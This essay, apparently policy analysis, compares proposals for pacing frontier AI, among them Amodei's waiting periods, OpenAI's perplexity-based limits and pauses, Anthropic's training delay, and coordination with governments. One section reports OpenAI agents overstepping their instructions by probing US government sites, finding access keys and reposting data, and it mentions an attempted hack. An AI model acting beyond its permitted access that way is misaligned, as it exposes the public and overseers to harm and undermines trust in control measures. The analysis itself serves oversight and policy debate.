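| Waiting period Amodei proposes for a law | A frontier model has significantly greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days at first | Nothing, unless an agency extends it | A government agency |
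| OpenAI's proposed thresholds | A model reaches an agreed level | No fixed time | Sufficient safeguards | Not settled |
| OpenAI's September pause | Agents went beyond their instructions | No fixed time | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic's own decision | At least six weeks | Enough progress on safety and security | Anthropic |

The waiting periods have a definite length but can end before anyone has learned anything. The thresholds and OpenAI's pause stay in place until somebody is satisfied, which is better than a fixed period if that person is hard to satisfy. Only the proposed law clearly puts someone outside the company in charge.

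### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for companies with the most capable AI models. One of the law's five principles is a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. AI companies have for years used AI for smaller jobs, such as writing code that filters training data, and Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere between such jobs and full recursive self-improvement.

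Dario Amodei suggests a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", in a passage quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. During that time, nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic's own waiting period lasts 14 days and applies to each new model that advances the frontier. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that safety and security staff may use the model from the start, and that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei may lengthen the wait over time, and argues that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its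 successor. The newspaper sees the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

Two weeks is short compared with how long people have recently taken to learn about such systems. OpenAI first saw its agents misbehave more than seven weeks before the alert that led to containment in July, and METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. A 60-day wait would be longer than the first period, and a 90-day wait would be longer than both.

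A short wait also provides little evidence even if nothing goes wrong. If serious failures happen at random and somebody notices each one, 14 days without a failure lets reviewers be 95 percent confident only that failures average fewer than one every 4.7 days. After 60 days the limit is one every 20 days, and after 90 days it is one every 30. These figures assume normal use, but a company that keeps a model out of its main research will use it less, so failures will have fewer chances to appear.

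The wording also leaves some room for evasion, because a developer could release many small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly greater". Ten successive improvements of 5 percent would make a model 63 percent better, yet the developer might never have to wait. A better rule would compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period. Anthropic's pledge also covers only its own research, so another company with access to the model could start using it at once, whereas the proposed law would apply to everyone at the frontier.

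### How much time a waiting period gains

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research g times as fast as the one before, and the company has to wait W days before using it. By the end of the wait, the company has fallen behind by

W × (1 − 1/g) days,

measured at the new model's pace. If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait delays progress by only 2.3 days. If it makes research twice as fast, the delay is 7 days.

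Häggström, a long-standing critic of the race to build advanced AI, calculates that Anthropic's waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days over six generations of models. He offers this as a generous estimate because it assumes all progress stops during each wait. The table shows the total delay under his assumption and two others.

| Waiting period | Each model makes research 20% faster | Each model makes research twice as fast | No progress during the wait |
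|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days | 42 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 180 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 270 days | 540 days |

More detailed models give results in the same range. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They give the same explanation, that research continues with a model only slightly behind the newest.

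Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports AI Futures Project estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Waits of 14 days would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Lifland describes even these shorter delays as non-negligible and likes the idea of practising the technique, but he would make the wait longer. For the 60-to-90-day estimates, he generously assumes that the waits begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, so a rule that exempted small improvements would cause less delay.

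These estimates come from the model that had badly underestimated how fast progress would speed up by November, so the exact number of days is unreliable. The comparison with Amodei's own aim is more informative. He wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals would not gain that much time. In their results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days if the wait is 14 days, and by 2.1 days if it is 60. To gain a year at the second rate, companies would have to wait about 174 days after each model, and longer if the rate keeps falling. The agency's power to extend the wait therefore matters more than the initial 60 to 90 days.

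A waiting period can be useful even if it delays superintelligence by only a few weeks. It gives reviewers time to examine the newest model before that model starts changing the next one, and a hidden fault is less likely to affect the successor if they use that time to check carefully.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while insisting that developers should keep building smarter AI. OpenAI wants a limit even on safe systems because a perfectly aligned AI that was vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", as quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

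The proposal's two principles are that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. According to Faisal, OpenAI thinks the limits could loosen as people become more capable and more confident in safety techniques.

In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the first principle as it stands, because a limit that moves with a developer's confidence may never stop the developer. The second principle could restrict developers, but it would have to specify a level, a test of the safeguards and a judge, and OpenAI has so far suggested something specific only for the level.

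### Perplexity as a measure

OpenAI's suggestion is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

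loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity = e^loss.

The loss is therefore also the logarithm of the perplexity, and lower is better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using this measure to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's figures, although competitors can use them to see where it stands. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these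 figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from 37 percent with GPT-3.5 to 47 percent with the mathematics model, and would be about 50 percent in the range he is concerned about.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal by Pachocki under which developers could each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and discussing the strengths and weaknesses of loss as a measure.

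Loss has some advantages. Developers can measure it before the later stages of training, and Kaplan writes that they can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It has also remained informative while many benchmarks have become too easy. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers it to a limit on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Better methods and more chips both lower the loss, so a developer can't avoid the limit by training more efficiently.

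Such a limit might matter soon if log-perplexity keeps falling at its recent pace. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the slower rate but less than five months at the faster one, hardly enough time to develop a new way of monitoring models.

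This acceleration is uncertain. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note that the test data came from OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the amount of data is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may result from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity does not reflect most of what happens after pretraining. Developers teach a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

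Mowshowitz points out that pretraining strength barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. OpenAI's models became far more useful in those years, mostly through later training and through reasoning at length before answering, but a loss measurement would have reflected almost none of this improvement. Giving a model more time to reason doesn't lower its perplexity, so the same model can become more capable without approaching a loss limit.

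A limit on loss alone could therefore push development in a worse direction. Lorica describes two concerns from Anthropic. The first is that developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The second is that they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods, so the limit would build up an overhang of ideas.

The numbers are also hard to compare between companies. Models divide text into tokens in different ways and learn from different data, both of which affect the score. A common test would need text that no company had used in training, and code from one company's own projects would not be neutral. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons within one company's models are useful enough to start with. They can show that a company is accelerating, but not whether two competitors are keeping to the same limit.

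A limit would give developers, who normally want high test scores, a reason to want low ones. It would probably be easy for them to make a model slightly worse at predicting a particular set of texts, for instance by leaving similar material out of its training. Outside evaluators would therefore have to choose the test data and keep it secret.

It is also unclear where the limit should be. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an informed guess, and a dangerous ability could appear above it. Perplexity also does not compare a model with people, which is the comparison OpenAI's first principle is about. For example, a model may be worse at programming than people are, even if it predicts code better than any programmer.

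For these reasons, perplexity works better as an early warning than as the only limit. A rule could require a review when either the loss or a capability score measured after all training crosses a set level. Based on the figures for GPT-4o and o3, a capability threshold of 140 would have triggered a review of o3, but the loss would not have. Lorica would give at least as much attention to AI's share of the work of developing new models and to whether people are getting better at monitoring these systems. Both are closer to what people need to know, but harder to express as a single number.

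Amodei's fifth principle also sets a threshold, blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He thinks disputes over whether a model is safe enough are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. A cap is easier to define and check, since inspectors can count chips without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. However, it slows safe research as well as dangerous research, and researchers can still make progress by finding more efficient methods. Despite his doubts about judging safety, Lifland supports giving the government power to block training and releases, because he considers that better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

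### A pause after incidents and a delay without one

OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed a review of several summer incidents hours earlier. Its agents had been searching US government websites and had gone beyond what they were asked to do. In one case, they found developer keys for access to government data at the Department of Education, but gathered only public information. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

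Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Both agencies reported finding no harm. OpenAI was therefore responding to a warning sign before it led to serious damage, as people who favour gradual change hope developers will.

It was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first followed the Hugging Face break-in. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. The condition is sensible, but OpenAI did not name a safeguard, a test it had to pass or anyone outside the company who would check. In early July the company had resumed its hacking tests before it understood what its agents were doing, so its confidence is weak evidence that the problem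 is solved.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without an incident prompting it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) gives the main reasons as protecting model weights and improving the quality of alignment. Anyone who steals the weights, which are the model's parameters, can run the model without its developer's controls. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

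Anthropic also used the time to work on safety and security. According to Parekh, it had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including some of its most senior capability researchers. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to detect misuse.

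Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly low. Both claims can be true, because delaying one training run may cost Anthropic a good deal commercially while hardly slowing the field, since research continues in the meantime. The model also doesn't measure how much safer the next system will be because 100 more people worked on safeguards. Any substantial good from the delay will probably come from that work.

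### Why one company's restraint may fail

If one company pauses, others may overtake it, so its pause can delay the frontier by no more than the length of its lead. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for five months. The frontier stands still for at most three months, until the rival catches up, and then moves at the rival's pace. For the last two months of the pause, the first company is behind and has less influence over what others do.

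The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint". By this arithmetic, individual companies have little capability restraint, however good their intentions, and most of it has to come from agreements and governments.

Senior people at the companies have said much the same. In July 2026 the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to pace AI development. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. In an essay quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, published in September, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. Meanwhile, OpenAI continued to compete at the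 frontier. One would expect this if no company thinks it can safely slow down alone, though it may also look hypocritical.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed to solve the problem in three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could check whether it kept its promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic has committed to the first step and begun working with such evaluators.

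The first step makes the second more practical, because a company is more likely to wait if it can tell that its competitors are waiting. But evaluators can only report a broken promise, so someone else has to impose any penalty. Amodei also warned that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel, even if its purpose is safety.

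The US government has taken some steps in this direction. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman said that companies had agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to establish safety standards and best practices. Amodei writes that the accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. Advocating these steps is much weaker than requiring them, and a standard has little effect on a company that can ignore it. Altman hoped the accord could lead to a discussion about perplexity limits, which suggests that the companies had not yet agreed on any.

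Contacts with China are at an earlier stage. Condon reports that in September President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards an incident-reporting hotline between the two countries. A hotline could help each government avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not slow AI development, and Trump told reporters after the agreement that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

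### Too little restraint or too much

Häggström objects to more than the length of the wait. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid doing so. On this view, Anthropic should stop whether or not OpenAI does. He supports a position called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it, while Scott Alexander has argued against it.

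The strength of his argument depends partly on how a catastrophe would happen. Suppose two companies each independently have a 10 percent chance of causing one. The combined risk is 19 percent, and it falls to 10 percent if one company stops. Stopping is then worthwhile unless it makes the other company so reckless that its own risk rises above 19 percent. But if the danger comes only from whichever company first builds superintelligence, stopping mainly changes which company that is. It then lowers the risk only if the remaining company is more careful, or if governments or competitors act because of the example.

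Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but this would be more convincing if the company had said what evidence would change its mind. In September he also gave a reason for slowing down now that would not have applied in 2023, when others called for a pause. He argued that models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers. He thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from present models.

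Lifland disagrees with him about how much time people need. He does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. He expects making the risk very small would take many years. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a slowdown lasting many years would need China's cooperation.

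Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This reverses the usual order, in which countries agree first and stop afterwards. Pausing first would make an offer to negotiate more credible, but the United States would use up its lead during the talks, and China might benefit by prolonging them.

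A large lead leaves room for some delay, since a country far ahead can wait two months and stay ahead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China, such as the export controls that Amodei supports. Opponents of slowing down would rather keep the whole lead. Trump said that those who want brakes "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". The argument against delay is stronger when the proposed pause lasts longer than the lead.

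Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, a delay of several months would mean that some people die who could have lived. This is a stronger argument against a long pause than against a short wait, and its strength also depends on what a rule restricts. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts only research on more capable AI, so a company could let medical researchers use the new model throughout.

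Another question is who should decide. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers and so spread to its competitors. Mowshowitz agrees that this sometimes works, but considers Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate. If so, a race to match it will not achieve enough. Companies also answer to investors when they choose their pace. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before it announced its wait. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI stresses that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. It is reassuring that machines don't make the decision, but the people who do work for a company that gains from moving quickly.

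Voluntary rules still have some value while there is no law because they give outsiders a record of what works. Legislators could use evidence from Anthropic's 14-day waits to set a legal waiting period. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and he wants companies that comply to remain open to lawsuits for harm. Both provisions would give companies a reason to be more careful than the federal law requires.

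### A checklist for any such rule

The same questions apply whether the rule covers a frontier model or a company's new coding agent.

1. Is the wait longer than the measured learning time? The organisation should measure this in a drill, by planting a fault in a test copy and recording how long people take to put it right. The slowest drills are a better guide than the average. If most take 10 days but one in five takes 40, a 14-day wait will be too short for a fifth of such problems. A rule that has no measurement behind it should start with a long wait and shorten it as the evidence comes in.

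2. What work will people do during it? The rule should set out this work in advance and state what the system may not do in the meantime. A new coding agent might work on copies of the company's software, for example, but have no power to change its own tests or permissions. Anthropic's training delay does well on this question, because the company moved staff to particular safety and security problems.

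3. What result would extend it? People should write this down before they see any results, when they have less reason to explain a bad one away. A company might extend a wait by 30 days after any attempt by the system to get around a restriction, or whenever reviewers are still finding new serious faults in the final week. The rule should also say what happens if the tests are inconclusive. If the wait ends automatically, an overworked reviewer helps the system through by doing nothing. If it continues until someone independent signs a decision to end it, delay in the review keeps the restriction in place. Anthropic has said that unsatisfactory progress would extend its training delay, but its 14-day wait has no such condition, and OpenAI has not published the safeguards that would end a pause like the one in September.
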